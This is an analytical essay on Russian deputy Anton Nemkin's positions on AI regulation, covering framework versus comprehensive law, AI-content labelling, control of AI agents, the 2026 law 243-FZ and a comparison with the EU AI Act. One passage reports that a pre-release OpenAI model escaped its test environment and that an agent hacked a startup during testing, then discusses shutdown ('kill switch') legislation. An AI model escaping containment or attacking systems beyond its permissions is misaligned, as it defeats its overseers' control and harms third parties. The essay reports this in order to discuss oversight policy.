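# Anton Nemkin on whether Russia needs a general AI law or targeted rules

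## Who is Anton Nemkin, and what was Russia deciding about AI law?

Anton Nemkin (born 1983) is a Russian politician from United Russia, the governing party. He entered the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, in 2021 on the party's list, sat on its information policy committee and coordinated the party's "Digital Russia" project. He graduated from the academy of the FSB, Russia's security service, and served in the FSB until 2014. In 2018 he founded Sochi Digital Valley, a fund with an estimated 250 million roubles of private investment. It is unclear whether he still has a seat. Lenta.ru's *В Госдуме призвали не допустить потери контроля человека над ИИ* (2026) still described him as a deputy on 15 September 2026, when he called for human control over AI agents without slowing the technology down. Russia elected a new Duma that month, and his name is missing from the 140 United Russia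 list winners in Life.ru's *Депутаты Госдумы IX созыва 2026* (2026). That makes a seat less likely, but he could still hold one of the 209 the party won in single-member constituencies or receive a list seat that a winner declined. Four of the 140, including the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, had already declined theirs.

During Nemkin's term, Russian officials argued over whether the country needed an AI law yet and what kind it should be. The argument depended on a distinction between three ways of regulating AI.

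A framework law sets definitions, principles and powers, and leaves detailed duties to later laws and government decrees. The Russian government began drafting one in February 2026. According to Business Magazine's *Russian Government to Introduce Soft Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Market* (2026), the government planned to define common AI terms and decide how responsibility for errors would be divided, without placing new obligations on most businesses.

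A comprehensive law puts detailed, binding duties for the whole economy into a single text. The standard example is the EU AI Act, which applies stricter rules to riskier systems and bans some uses, such as social scoring.

Targeted regulation means separate rules for individual uses or harms, and Russia already had some. *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model* (Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko, 2025), a survey by researchers at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, gives as an example an article that a 2023 amendment added to the federal law on information. The article sets conditions for collecting data to analyse internet users' preferences. Recommendation algorithms depend on such data, and the article applies to AI systems that collect and analyse it, although it does not mention AI.

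For a company, the three approaches differ mainly in when it learns its obligations and from which document. Once a comprehensive law passes, a developer can look up its duties in the text. After a framework law passes, it may know only what the state counts as AI and which body will write the rules. A targeted rule affects only developers that run the kind of service it covers. The three can coexist, and a law that its drafters call a framework may still contain binding duties, so the label alone is a poor guide to what a company must do.

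### What Russia had before 2026

Before 2026 Russia had a presidential strategy on AI, a voluntary code and a system of legal experiments, but no framework law or comprehensive law.

President Vladimir Putin approved the National AI Strategy by decree in October 2019. It is a planning document that mainly binds the state. According to CSET's English translation, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), the Strategy is the basis for government programmes and the plans of state-owned corporations, and the government must report to the president on progress every year. The Strategy affects companies indirectly. Buryaga and colleagues explain that when it names a technology, the state has recognised that technology, and its developers can then qualify for public support and preferential tax treatment.

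The Strategy leaned against a single AI law. Buryaga and colleagues describe its approach as a decentralised system of rules. The reasons they give are that no single framework law could yet cover so many different technologies and that drafting one artificially would hold back development. A government policy paper of August 2020 continued in the same direction, calling for rules that would encourage AI and avoid restricting it.

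The February 2024 update ran to about 40 pages of amendments and additions. The 2019 text had cited Russia's mathematical schooling and olympiad victories as grounds for expecting international leadership, though it already said that the few leading players on the world market were raising barriers against everyone else. The new version added a list of problems that arose in 2022 and 2023, after what it calls unilateral restrictive measures by unfriendly countries. According to TASS, the state news agency, these included a lack of data-processing capacity, underdeveloped domestic AI products, and shortages of skilled people and innovative research. The document also mentioned foreign decisions to restrict access to AI technology.

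The update also set numerical targets for 2030, whereas CSET described the 2019 goals as qualitative. The annual volume of AI development and operation services was to grow from 12 billion roubles in 2022 to at least 60 billion. Universities were to produce 15,500 AI graduates a year, up from 3,000. Public trust in AI was to rise from 55% to at least 80%.

Those targets can support either side of the argument about a law. A government that wants a fivefold increase in output from an industry short of chips and staff has an obvious reason not to burden it with regulation. The trust target gives some support for a law, since people may be more willing to rely on AI if they know who is responsible for its mistakes. Neither inference appears in TASS's account of the decree, which is about capacity and growth.

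The second instrument was the AI Ethics Code of 2021. It covers civilian AI only, and only those ethical questions that Russian legislation and technical regulations do not yet settle. The text of the code, *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, addresses everyone involved in an AI system's life: developers, data suppliers, manufacturers, operators, customers, even the officials who write the rules. Some of what it asks is quite concrete:

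- Signatories should check that their algorithms and datasets do not deliberately discriminate, and assess the risks of a system at different stages of its life.
- They should tell people that they are dealing with an AI system where human rights or critical areas of life are at stake, and let them end the interaction.
- They should keep systems under human oversight, for instance by logging significant human decisions, and make it possible for a person to cancel a socially or legally significant decision where that is reasonable.
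- They may not hand responsible moral choices to a machine. A person or a company must always answer for the consequences.

One clause covers "strong" AI, meaning general-purpose systems. It recommends that signatories cooperate to identify how such systems might arise and prevent the threats from them, and it places their use under state control.

An organisation joins by applying to a commission, which keeps a public register of signatories. It should appoint an ethics officer when it joins if possible, or within two months if not. The AI Alliance, an association, runs the commission's secretariat. Buryaga and colleagues report that 335 businesses, 21 federal and regional agencies and 50 international parties had signed by April 2025.

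The code is not enforceable the way a law is. Joining is voluntary, so a developer that stays out has no obligations under it. For those that join, the text provides no fines, inspections or procedure for expulsion. The commission can consider applications, keep the register and set up working groups. Signatories may compile a collection of best and worst practices, which could embarrass a careless firm, but the code does not require them to. Much of the wording is only advisory ("it is recommended"), and where it is firm, as in the ban on systems built to cause harm, the code states no consequence for a breach. A signatory that breaks criminal law or personal data law faces the same penalties as a company that has not signed.

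The code's one practical incentive is a provision that lets the state consider membership when it gives out support. A subsidy programme that made signing a condition would put real pressure on firms to join, but much less pressure to comply, because the code doesn't require anyone to check what a firm does after joining.

Experimental legal regimes, the third instrument, do have legal force. They are time-limited exemptions from ordinary rules that let approved participants test a technology under supervision; other countries call them regulatory sandboxes. A federal law of July 2020, No. 258-FZ, created the general system, and Moscow had received its own AI regime under a separate law three months earlier. The account in Buryaga and colleagues shows how a regime under the general law comes into being and what then binds the participants:

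1. The technology has to be eligible. A government resolution of October 2020 lists ten types with about 50 subtypes, among them machine learning, computer vision, speech recognition and robotics.
2. The government issues a resolution for the particular experiment, which introduces the regime and approves its programme.
3. Participants can then disregard specific provisions that stand in the way of the test, without the legal liability that would normally follow.
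4. While the experiment runs, they must keep a register of the intellectual property it produces, including anything made with AI. Amendments of July 2024 also brought in liability insurance for harm.
5. If an AI system harms someone, a commission investigates the circumstances. The Ministry of Economic Development laid down the commission's procedure only in November 2024, four years after the law.

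The driverless freight corridor on the M-11 "Neva" motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg is one such regime. The government set it up with a resolution of 17 October 2022 approving a programme for highly automated vehicles on that road. In December 2022, another resolution introduced a regime for such vehicles in several regions. Experimental regimes can also exempt participants from ordinary rules. In AI-assisted health care, for example, the usual requirements concerning a state ethics committee and expert council do not apply under such a regime.

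Experiments of this kind can give legislators evidence about which old rules block a technology and what goes wrong without them. But the evidence was narrow, because 13 of the 16 regimes running when Buryaga and colleagues wrote concerned driverless vehicles. The state can have learned little about chatbots or AI-generated video from lorries on the M-11.

### The argument over a law, 2024 to early 2026

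Alexander Khinshtein, who then chaired the Duma's information policy committee, thought these instruments insufficient. In April 2024 he told journalists that AI needed its own law. According to Interfax's *AI law necessary in Russia* (2024), he said that only two Russian laws mentioned AI, and only in provisions that refer to other rules. He welcomed the ethical declarations that businesses had accepted, but did not think they could replace legislation when AI was spreading into more areas of life. He compared AI with the internet, which Russia already regulated, and asked why AI should be treated differently. He also said AI should not be left to evolve without human control.

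It is hard to tell how much regulation Khinshtein wanted, because drafting had not begun. He spoke of giving AI "a certain legal framework" and warned against halting technical progress, which sounds closer to a framework law than to the European model. The subject was to be included in discussions on a Digital Code, a larger project involving the Ministry of Digital Development. Khinshtein left the Duma in December 2024, and Sergey Boyarsky took over the committee. Nemkin was a member of the committee, but Khinshtein was speaking for himself when he called for a separate law, so his call is not evidence of what Nemkin thought.

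The government took a different position. In February 2025 Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that this was not the time to start regulating AI development and use as such. The small news site www1.ru, which carried the remark in *Россия откладывает регулирование искусственного интеллекта на два года*, reported that there would be no AI legislation for two years. The reasons were that premature restrictions could slow the technology down and that Russia should first watch how other countries fared. The government acknowledged that a state could also act too late.

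Grigorenko's objection did not rule out narrower rules. www1.ru noted in the same report that the government had sent the Duma a proposal in December to require developers to insure against harm from their technologies, and that United Russia had been working since 2023 on a bill against fraud committed with AI. Khinshtein and Grigorenko said similar things about the need to protect innovation, but they differed over timing and over whether AI as a whole was yet a suitable subject for a law.

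By spring 2025, before the two years were up, a working group of legal scholars, experts and people from the IT market had produced a draft that went well beyond a framework. As Buryaga and colleagues describe it, the draft sorted AI systems by risk and banned those whose risk was unacceptable. It also required labelling, set out liability for harm to life, health and property, and made insurance compulsory for operators of high-risk systems. Under its copyright rules, a work with no essential human contribution would belong to the operator of the AI system. These provisions are close to the European approach.

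Buryaga and colleagues favoured a slower, step-by-step approach. They borrow an argument from two other Russian scholars, Baturin and Polubinskaya, that one cannot design statutory regulation for "things whose operating principles are not fully understood". This argument is weaker than it looks, because states regulate many things, including medicines, by their effects before anyone can fully explain how they work. It is a stronger objection to rules on how a model must be built than to rules on who pays when it causes harm.

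A multi-party working group in the Duma also took up AI regulation that spring. Kesarev's *AI Regulation in Russia* (2025), a consultancy memo, expected the group's first results in the autumn and noted that in August Russia still had no comprehensive system of AI rules. The memo also describes the state's AI programme as "catch-up development", shaped by sanctions, a fall in venture investment and the emigration of skilled staff. It does not connect this with Grigorenko's caution, but the two are consistent, because a country trying to catch up has more to lose from a rule that slows its own firms.

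In February 2026 the government began work on a framework law for AI. Grigorenko's office announced the decision, a year after he had called regulation premature. One reason was the risk to citizens in health care, education, the courts and public safety, where the government judged AI errors to be especially dangerous. The other was that people outside this effort were already drafting rules, and Business Magazine reported that their proposals were often fragmented or contradictory. The government wanted to be the single place where ministries, companies and professional associations reconciled their positions.

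The planned law reflected both reasons. It would define common terms, set criteria for which products count as Russian, and include rules on responsibility for a system's errors, labelling of AI-generated content, and copyright. Using AI to commit a crime would become an aggravating circumstance. Reflecting the earlier worry about slowing development, the law would place no general mandatory requirements on business outside critical infrastructure. Law 243-FZ, the AI law that Russia eventually adopted, was signed in July 2026, about seven months before the two-year pause was due to end.

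## What did Nemkin say about a framework law, and what were his reasons?

Nemkin's earliest known proposal on AI was a targeted measure. In May 2024, a month after Khinshtein called for a separate AI law, Nemkin told the state news agency RIA Novosti that deputies were developing the concept of a law on labelling AI-generated content. Two years later, in another RIA interview, he said he expected the Duma to take up framework legislation. By then he thought the lack of definitions was making all other work on AI harder.

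### The labelling proposal of May 2024

The idea came from the Russian Technological University, which wrote to the digital development minister in May 2023 asking for a compulsory graphic sign on AI-generated content. Nemkin took it up because people were finding it hard to tell the real from the unreal, according to Realnoe Vremya's *Labelling AI-generated content*. He said that without control, AI services could eventually produce huge quantities of unverified text and "completely invented facts, figures and data".

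His proposal had two parts. First, Russian AI services would have to automatically label every text they generated. He suggested a graphic mark or a watermark that was unobtrusive but noticeable to any user. Second, Roskomnadzor, the state communications regulator, would gain the power to identify "destructive" content made with AI. Sites distributing that content would then have to mark it, and content distributed for illegal purposes could be blocked.

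Nemkin admitted that it was not yet clear how to tell how much of a text a machine had written. Automatic labelling was a way to avoid that problem, because if a service labels everything it produces, nobody has to judge the finished text. That works as long as the text stays where the service generated it. But copying the text into a document does not carry over a visible mark on the chatbot's page, and if the user then rewrites half the text, it is again unclear how much of it a machine wrote.

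Airat Khairullin, the digital development minister of Tatarstan, asked in Realnoe Vremya's *‘Made using AI’* how much a person must contribute before the result stops counting as the work of a neural network. He also asked whether the rule would cover things people make for private use. Vasil Zakiev, a technology entrepreneur interviewed for the same article, said he had used AI to create his own comment and asked whether that had made it worse.

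Starting with Russian services left another gap, because anyone who wanted unlabelled text could use a foreign chatbot. Nemkin seems to have meant this only as a first step, and the choice is understandable because Russian authorities can enforce rules most easily against Russian companies.

Even this narrow measure needed new legal terms. Khinshtein had warned in February 2024 that labelling would require adding many of them to legislation, including "deepfake" and "neural network", according to www1.ru's *Tightening the Screws on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Nemkin said in May that work on the wording of "basic definitions" was continuing. Realnoe Vremya's *AI content labelling* reported in autumn 2025 that the Duma's discussions had brought no results and that Russian law still did not define a deepfake or synthetic content. Public opposition does not explain the delay, since 56% of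 respondents to a survey by the recruitment site SuperJob wanted a labelling law and 15% were against one.

### What he is not known to have said

In his one known remark about AI from 2025, Nemkin denied on 3 September that Max, Russia's new national messenger, would use AI to inform on its users. He told state media that there were "no technical capabilities or legal grounds" for this, as quoted in Meduza's *Russian lawmaker says new mandatory messenger app will not use AI* (2025). By saying there were no legal grounds, he assumed that existing law already limited what an AI system could do with private messages. That assumption is slightly at odds with his complaint, nine months later, that AI lacked proper regulation.

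Nemkin has no known comments from 2023 to 2025 on the National AI Strategy, the AI Ethics Code, experimental legal regimes, or when Russia should adopt a general law. He speaks to the press often, so such comments may exist. Without them, it is unclear whether he agreed with Grigorenko's view in February 2025 that regulation was premature, or what he thought of the stricter draft that deputies were discussing that April. Another deputy, Andrey Svintsov, wanted to begin regulating AI with compulsory labelling, according to www1.ru's *Technology Development or Security?* (2025). That resembles Nemkin's 2024 proposal, but it doesn't show what Nemkin thought in 2025.

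### The interview of June 2026

RIA Novosti published Nemkin's fullest statement on 9 June 2026, and Prime's *Законопроект о регулировании ИИ могут рассмотреть до конца 2026 года* (2026) reports it at length. Nemkin said that AI was already part of everyday life and that people were seeing generated content on social networks. He said Russia needed to create a legal basis for AI and define the concepts and principles that would govern how the state and society treated it. He added that deputies were working on this and expected to begin considering framework legislation before the end of the year.

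Nemkin used "framework" in its ordinary sense, and in this account he did not ask for risk classes, bans or detailed duties for developers.

His main worry was that AI lacked full legal regulation. He said it was in effect uncodified and that legislation had no specialised terms or definitions for it. This made any work in the field difficult, from countering abuse to designing support measures, and the problem was more pressing because neural networks were spreading rapidly into almost every area of life.

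He overstated this somewhat. The 2020 law on Moscow's AI experiment does define AI, roughly as technology that imitates human cognitive functions, although only for the purposes of that law. Russia also had rules on AI, even though they were not codified. *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025) describes how the country was already regulating AI.

Nemkin then turned to practical risks. He said AI could be misused for fraud, hacking and deepfakes, and that it raised many questions about education, copyright and responsibility for generated content. He acknowledged that some areas, such as recommendation algorithms, already had separate rules, but called a comprehensive approach "extremely important". His word for "comprehensive", *комплексный*, means treating a subject as a whole. He had just spoken of framework legislation, so he was probably not asking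 for a comprehensive law like the EU's.

The other risk concerned the values carried by the images, meanings and narratives in AI-generated content. Nemkin said Russia had good systems of its own, whose developers tried to take traditional values into account, but products built on foreign language models still made up much of the market. If asked to draw a village house, he said, such a model would probably produce something like an American farm. Advertisements and other media would then repeat the picture, and such details would gradually shape how children and teenagers saw the world. He wanted young people protected from outside influence, above all from unfriendly states.

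The next evening RIA Novosti ran a second item, *В Госдуме призвали оберегать детей от влияния нейросетей* (2026), which was mostly about children. Nemkin doubted that anyone could ban them from using neural networks. He preferred to explain the technology to them, though he conceded that many could teach adults how to use it. He also said that a neural network is a tool, that the key role always stays with the human, and that the rules for using such technologies should reflect this principle. This was the closest he came that June to saying what principles the new legislation should contain.

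The Duma passed a framework law a month later, on 8 July. Nemkin's known comments since then have been about particular problems. In September he talked about control over AI agents, especially if they become able to interact with the internet and digital services on their own.

He returned to labelling on 28 October, in remarks carried by RT's *Российские платформы введут маркировку ИИ-контента с марта* (2026). He said that large platforms must make it technically possible to label AI-generated content from 1 March 2027, but that a technical button would not be enough, because the mark must not get lost and must stay noticeable to the audience. He had also wanted a noticeable label in 2024, but starting with the services that generate content rather than the platforms that carry it. RT identified him as first deputy chair of the Duma's committee on digital development and AI, which confirms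 that he kept a seat after the September election.

### Which of these problems need shared definitions?

In June, Nemkin argued that Russia could not fight abuse or support developers properly until it had a legal definition of AI. His argument holds for only some of the problems he listed.

Fraud and hacking are poor examples of the need for a framework law, because both are crimes in Russia whatever tools the offender uses. If someone clones a voice to talk a pensioner out of her savings, the prosecutor can prove the deception and the theft without a statutory definition of AI. The law would need a definition if it punished AI-assisted crime more heavily, because a court would then have to decide whether the offender used AI. Some deputies proposed such a change to Article 63 of the Criminal Code, but www1.ru reported in May 2025 that the government had declined to support it, calling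 it premature.

The same reasoning covers deepfakes used to defraud or defame. A duty to label deepfakes is different, because platforms need a definition of a deepfake or of synthetic content to know what they must label. But a labelling law could supply that definition by itself.

Definitions also do not prevent evasion. By August 2026 a working group had drafted amendments that would require users to label images, audio and video made with AI, according to CNews's *Российских пользователей обяжут маркировать материалы, созданные нейросетями* (2026). In Govorit Moskva's *Эксперт усомнился в эффективности обязательной маркировки ИИ-контента* (2026), Alexander Tokarenko, a member of an association of information security chiefs, objected that only law-abiding people would comply, but said that might change if AI systems themselves marked everything they produced. Nemkin had proposed a similar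 measure for text in 2024.

Recommendation algorithms, which Nemkin himself brought up, count against the argument. Legislators wrote the 2023 rules by describing the activity they wanted to control, without having to define AI. Education may not need a shared definition either. A university's own rules can prohibit students from submitting chatbot essays.

Copyright law needs to define how much a person must contribute to count as the author, and a definition of AI would do little to settle that dispute. Nemkin could not answer the question for text in 2024. Under the spring 2025 draft, a court would still have had to decide which human contributions were "essential", however carefully the law defined AI.

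His case is much better on responsibility for content. Suppose a chatbot produces a false accusation against a real person. The company that trained the model, the company that runs the service and the user who typed the request can each blame the other two. A law on liability has to define these roles, and so do laws on labelling, insurance and copyright. If each law defines "operator" differently, the same company may be an operator under one and not under another. A single set of definitions would prevent much of this inconsistency. Nemkin did not spell out this argument in the published parts of the interview, but I think responsibility for content is the item on his list that best supports a framework law.

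Nemkin is partly right about support measures, because a ministry that hands out subsidies or tax relief must know which products qualify. But Russia was already doing this to some extent through the National AI Strategy. Companies will also want a single definition to cover them when the state offers money, but not when it imposes duties. A definition broad enough for a labelling rule might let almost any software firm apply for a subsidy.

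Legal definitions help least with values, because defining AI in a statute will not change what a model draws when someone asks for a village house. Better training data or funding for Russian developers might change it. Limits on foreign models might too, but they would require a legal test of what makes a model foreign. The size of the problem is also uncertain. In the published account, Nemkin named no model and cited no test, although anyone could run one in a few minutes by asking several foreign models, in Russian, to draw a village house. If most of them drew a log house with carved window frames, the example would give his argument little support.

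### Rivals or stages?

Nemkin treats targeted rules and a framework law as parts of the same work. When he proposed labelling in 2024, he said that work on basic definitions was also under way. In June 2026 he mentioned Russia's existing rules on recommendation algorithms and did not suggest replacing them. In October, with the framework law in place, he asked for a labelling mechanism that works.

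Nemkin's claim that the absence of definitions hampers everything else suggests that they must come first, though he has not said so outright. According to Ferra.ru's *В Госдуме обозначили этапы будущего регулирования ИИ в России* (2026), Alexander Babakov, a deputy speaker of the Duma, said later that June that he expected terms and general principles at the first stage and rules for particular sectors after that. Nemkin's statements are compatible with Babakov's plan.

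In 2024 Nemkin started from one narrow duty and treated definitions as part of the drafting. By 2026 he wanted definitions for the whole field, and his worries had shifted from invented facts to crime and foreign cultural influence. This was a change of emphasis rather than a reversal, because he is not known to have opposed a general law at any point.

The government had begun drafting a framework law four months before Nemkin's interview, and Babakov described the government as the bill's initiator, so Nemkin did not put the idea on the agenda. He expected the Duma only to start considering the legislation by the end of the year, but it finished in a month and passed the bill. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, describe the law as a framework act of just 13 articles.

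## How does Nemkin weigh innovation against risk, and how does that compare with the EU?

Nemkin thinks Russia should keep developing AI while regulating it. He argued for this briefly on 10 June 2026, in comments about children, and more fully on 15 September, in comments about AI agents.

In the June comments, which RIA Novosti published the day after his interview on framework legislation, Nemkin doubted that a ban on children's use of AI would work. He also said that the last thing he wanted was for Russia to fall behind other countries in developing and understanding AI. He attached a condition, which was his principle that the human keeps the key role.

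Nemkin applied the same thinking to homework in October. He told RT that constant use of AI deprives pupils of independent work, but he would not recommend a complete ban. He said a child should try a problem first and then ask the model to check the reasoning, and that parents need not monitor every query. What it means for a person to keep the key role is fairly clear here, because a parent can ask the child to solve a similar problem without AI, but it is much less clear with an agent that works for hours unattended.

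### The September comments on agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running code or using online services. Nemkin told RT on 15 September that if AI kept developing at its current pace, control over agents would become one of the key questions of technological safety. *Россия сказала свое слово в споре с нейросетями* (2026), published in the weekly *Argumenti Nedeli*, quotes him as saying that a user can just close the window if a chatbot makes a mistake, but the consequences are quite different once an autonomous agent has access to real systems.

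A chatbot's mistake usually does harm only after a person acts on it, while an agent can do the harm itself. The contrast is a little too neat, since closing the chat window does not help someone who has already followed bad medical advice.

Nemkin nevertheless rejected stopping AI or artificially slowing it down. In the remarks published by Lenta.ru, he said that progress would continue anyway, and that if some countries gave up developing AI, others would not. He thought it more important to understand what the technology can and cannot do, assign responsibility for it, and prevent situations in which a person "effectively loses control over the system". He saw the AI rules in force in Russia since 1 September as only a first stage. According to Regions.ru's *ИИ может выйти из-под контроля* (2026), he also said that the law should keep up with the technology without excessively restricting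 useful work.

Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, had called for a slowdown that month. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. Altman had also just agreed that the risk of AI causing human extinction was serious, and that companies and governments needed to show it was unacceptable. Nemkin names none of them in the published remarks, but the timing suggests he had such calls in mind.

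The law may not be able to keep up with AI as fully as Nemkin demands. Ilya Pashchenko, a legal scholar at Kuban State University, points out in *Законопроект об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) that AI agents came into mass use only in 2025, and concludes that regulation will always lag behind. Rules about responsibility should stay useful longer than rules about particular kinds of system, because someone has to pay for damage whatever kind of system causes it. This supports Nemkin's emphasis on responsibility, but he has not said whether the developer, the company or the employee who gave an agent access should pay when it deletes the company's records.

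"Human control" leaves a similar choice open. Making an agent ask permission for every step is safe but leaves it with little use, and an agent that never asks may empty a bank account before anyone notices. A workable rule would have to list the actions that need approval, such as large payments or changes to a hospital's systems, and the choice of actions would determine much of the balance between innovation and risk. Nemkin does not discuss this in his published comments.

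### Does "others will not stop" rule out an agreement?

Nemkin has a strong argument against Russia stopping alone. Russia would lose the benefits of AI, and the agents that worry him would still arrive from abroad. Worldwide risk would hardly fall, because the most powerful models come from American and Chinese companies.

The argument is much weaker against an agreement under which each country slows down only if the others do too, because how countries would act without an agreement does not show how they would act under one. To reject such an agreement, Nemkin would also have to argue, for instance, that some countries would refuse to sign, or would sign and then cheat.

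How serious that problem is depends on what governments want. If each would prefer to slow down as long as its rivals did, they mainly need a reliable way to check on one another. If each would rather race whatever the others did, the agreement also needs penalties.

Sergei Kuznetsov, who heads the data analysis and AI department at the Higher School of Economics, told RT in October that the threats from AI were real but that effective international control would be extremely difficult to establish. Another specialist, Vladimir Leshchenko, was more hopeful, telling RT the day before Nemkin's comments were published that a mechanism for regulating AI development existed. Nemkin's argument needs to answer Kuznetsov's objection, but the difficulty of control does not show that an agreement would be worthless.

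A slowdown would also not necessarily be bad for Russia. A deal that limited only the most powerful models would bind American and Chinese companies first and give Russian developers time to catch up, but one that froze every country at its current level would make Russia's lag permanent. Someone who mainly wants Russia not to fall behind therefore has a reason to look at the terms before deciding. Nemkin is not known to have discussed any such deal, although he did say that developing Russian technology did not rule out international cooperation.

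### Does a Russian model make AI safer?

Nemkin also told RT that Russia needed its own models, infrastructure and specialists, because it could not control the risks of AI if critical technologies, computing power and key decisions lay outside its jurisdiction. The government had already accepted this argument for technological sovereignty. Pashchenko notes that the digital ministry had listed sovereignty among the three aims of its draft AI law in March.

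Jurisdiction gives a state real powers. A Russian court can order a Russian company to hand over an agent's logs or switch the agent off, but a company in California can ignore such an order. A foreign supplier can also withdraw its service, which would be serious for a hospital that depended on it.

But the power to give an order is useful only if somebody can carry it out. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked a technology startup during testing, after the pre-release model GPT-5.6 Sol had escaped its test environment. American jurisdiction over OpenAI did not prevent the escape. Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, responded with the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to make sure that they could always turn a model off, slow it down or pause it, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’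 bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Lieu's office. A Russian developer would have to build that ability too. Domestic models would also do little to protect Russia against attacks by foreign agents.

Nemkin conflates where a model was developed with where it runs. If a Russian company downloads a published foreign model and runs it on servers in Moscow, Russian authorities can inspect those servers and turn them off. But they cannot make the foreign developer explain how it trained the model, so they may miss a hidden flaw. A Russian-made model would help them find such flaws, provided that they asked the right questions and the developer had tested the model properly.

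Sovereignty may also have drawbacks. In reviews of the March draft, large companies and business associations warned that it would create serious risks for businesses and the public, according to Meduza's *Russian businesses warn AI regulation bill would raise costs and restrict access* (2026). Their concerns included access to advanced technology. A rule that pushed users towards a weaker domestic model would give the state control but expose users to more mistakes.

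Some users may not want the state to have that control. Anyone who believed the Max messenger rumour that Nemkin denied in 2025 would have seen Russian jurisdiction as the source of the danger.

Nemkin's claim can be read narrowly as saying only that jurisdiction is necessary for control, and he may well accept that it is not sufficient. Even this claim is too strong as a general rule, because the EU tries to control foreign models by setting conditions for selling them in its market. Russia has less leverage over foreign developers because other countries already restrict its access to AI technology, so Nemkin's case for domestic models is stronger for Russia than it would be for the EU.

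### What the EU AI Act requires in December 2026

The EU AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. It mostly ranks systems by what people use them for. The European Commission describes four levels of risk.

| Level of risk | Example | What the Act does | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Collecting faces from the internet indiscriminately to build a recognition database | Bans the practice | Eight bans have applied since February 2025, and a ninth since 2 December 2026 |
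| High | Software that sorts job applicants' CVs | Requires risk assessment, suitable data, activity logs and human oversight, among other things | Postponed to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts |
| Transparency | A chatbot | Requires that users know they are dealing with a machine | Applies since August 2026 |
| Minimal or none | A spam filter | Adds no new rules | Nothing to comply with |

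The ninth ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, also gives 2 December as the ban's starting date.

General-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, have separate rules on matters such as transparency and copyright. If a model could pose systemic risks because it is very capable or widely used, its provider must also assess and reduce those risks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to evaluate such models, require corrections and issue fines.

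The postponement came from an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026. It gave high-risk systems in sensitive areas such as employment another 16 months beyond the original August 2026 deadline. The law firm Steptoe points out that it did not suspend duties that already applied. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for checking compliance, which made the burden on companies heavier than expected.

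The EU's delay gives some support to Nemkin's warning about excessive restrictions. It also shows that a comprehensive law, like a framework law, can depend on later documents. The EU had written the duties in detail, but companies were still waiting for standards on how to comply. The delay is weaker evidence against the duties themselves, because the EU kept them and added a ban in the same amendment.

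### The Russian draft that resembled it

Russia had considered something similar in the strict draft of spring 2025, "On Regulating AI Systems in Russia". The draft would have banned systems with an "unacceptable level of risk", the EU's name for its top risk level, and made state certification mandatory. According to Neznamov and colleagues, public discussion of it began in February 2025, and www1.ru reported in April that the Duma was discussing it.

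Experts quoted in the report feared that hasty and strict rules would limit what companies and users could do and lead to technological regression. The draft's effect would have depended largely on which practices it counted as unacceptable. The EU's list includes the untargeted collection of facial images and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. A Russian list could have covered quite different practices under the same heading. The law that Russia adopted in 2026 came from a later government bill.

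Nemkin is not known to have commented on the EU AI Act or on this draft, so any comparison with them has to be inferred from what he said about AI in general.

Neznamov and colleagues present Russia's "hybrid" approach, which combines legislation with ethical and technical rules, as a deliberate choice not to follow the EU's universal act. A government meeting under Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had endorsed such an approach in September 2023. All three authors work for Sberbank, a bank that develops AI and would have to comply with a strict law, so they have an interest in treating the lighter approach as settled. Their own account of the 2025 draft shows that this approach was still open to challenge.

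They also cite surveys in which the share of respondents who saw regulation as a major obstacle to AI fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. This fits poorly with the idea that rules are holding Russian AI back. But Russia had few binding AI rules in 2023, and the answers are weak evidence of how developers would react to certification.

Nemkin would probably agree with parts of the EU approach. He wants labels on AI-generated content and human control over AI systems, and the EU Act requires both in some cases. Its treatment of children is also close to his, since it bans AI that harmfully exploits people's vulnerabilities but does not forbid children to use chatbots.

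The bigger difference is in how the EU and Nemkin judge whether a system is dangerous. The EU's risk levels depend mainly on a system's purpose, so an agent that tidies a company's files could fall into the lowest level even if it has access to every server the company owns. The EU's rules for general-purpose models may cover the model the agent runs on, but they apply to that model's provider. In his September comments, Nemkin starts from what an agent can access, which is a better guide to this risk. His approach is less useful for CV-sorting software, which can treat thousands of applicants unfairly without acting on its own.

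Nemkin and the EU also differ over whom the rules should restrain. Bulat Nuriev, of the State University of Management in Moscow, compared Russian and EU rules on AI in public administration and found that the EU emphasizes civil liberties while Russia emphasizes state security. Nemkin's comments mostly fit the Russian approach. The dangers he describes come from criminals, foreign models and AI agents that escape control, whereas several of the EU bans limit what police and other authorities may do with AI. He is not known to have asked for similar limits on the Russian state.

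## How does the law Russia adopted in 2026 compare with what Nemkin asked for?

Law 243-FZ includes the basic definitions Nemkin wanted and some support for Russian models. It did little about fraud, and it left responsibility for content, the protection of children and control over AI agents for later. The government had covered some of this in its first draft, but cut that draft heavily before sending a bill to the Duma.

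### From the March draft to the July vote

The digital ministry published that draft on 18 March 2026 under the title "On the Foundations of State Regulation of the Fields of Application of AI Technologies". BGP Litigation's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes it as covering the full cycle of developing, deploying and using AI systems in Russia.

The draft divided those involved into four roles (model developer, system operator, service owner and user), each with its own duties. According to the law firm KKMP, a company is an operator if it uses someone else's model through a programming interface or adds its own prompts and filters to it. It also becomes a service owner, KKMP says, if it then opens the service to outside users. These roles would help a court decide who is responsible for a chatbot's false accusation. But separate duties for four groups fit badly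 with the government's promise in February to place no general mandatory requirements on most businesses.

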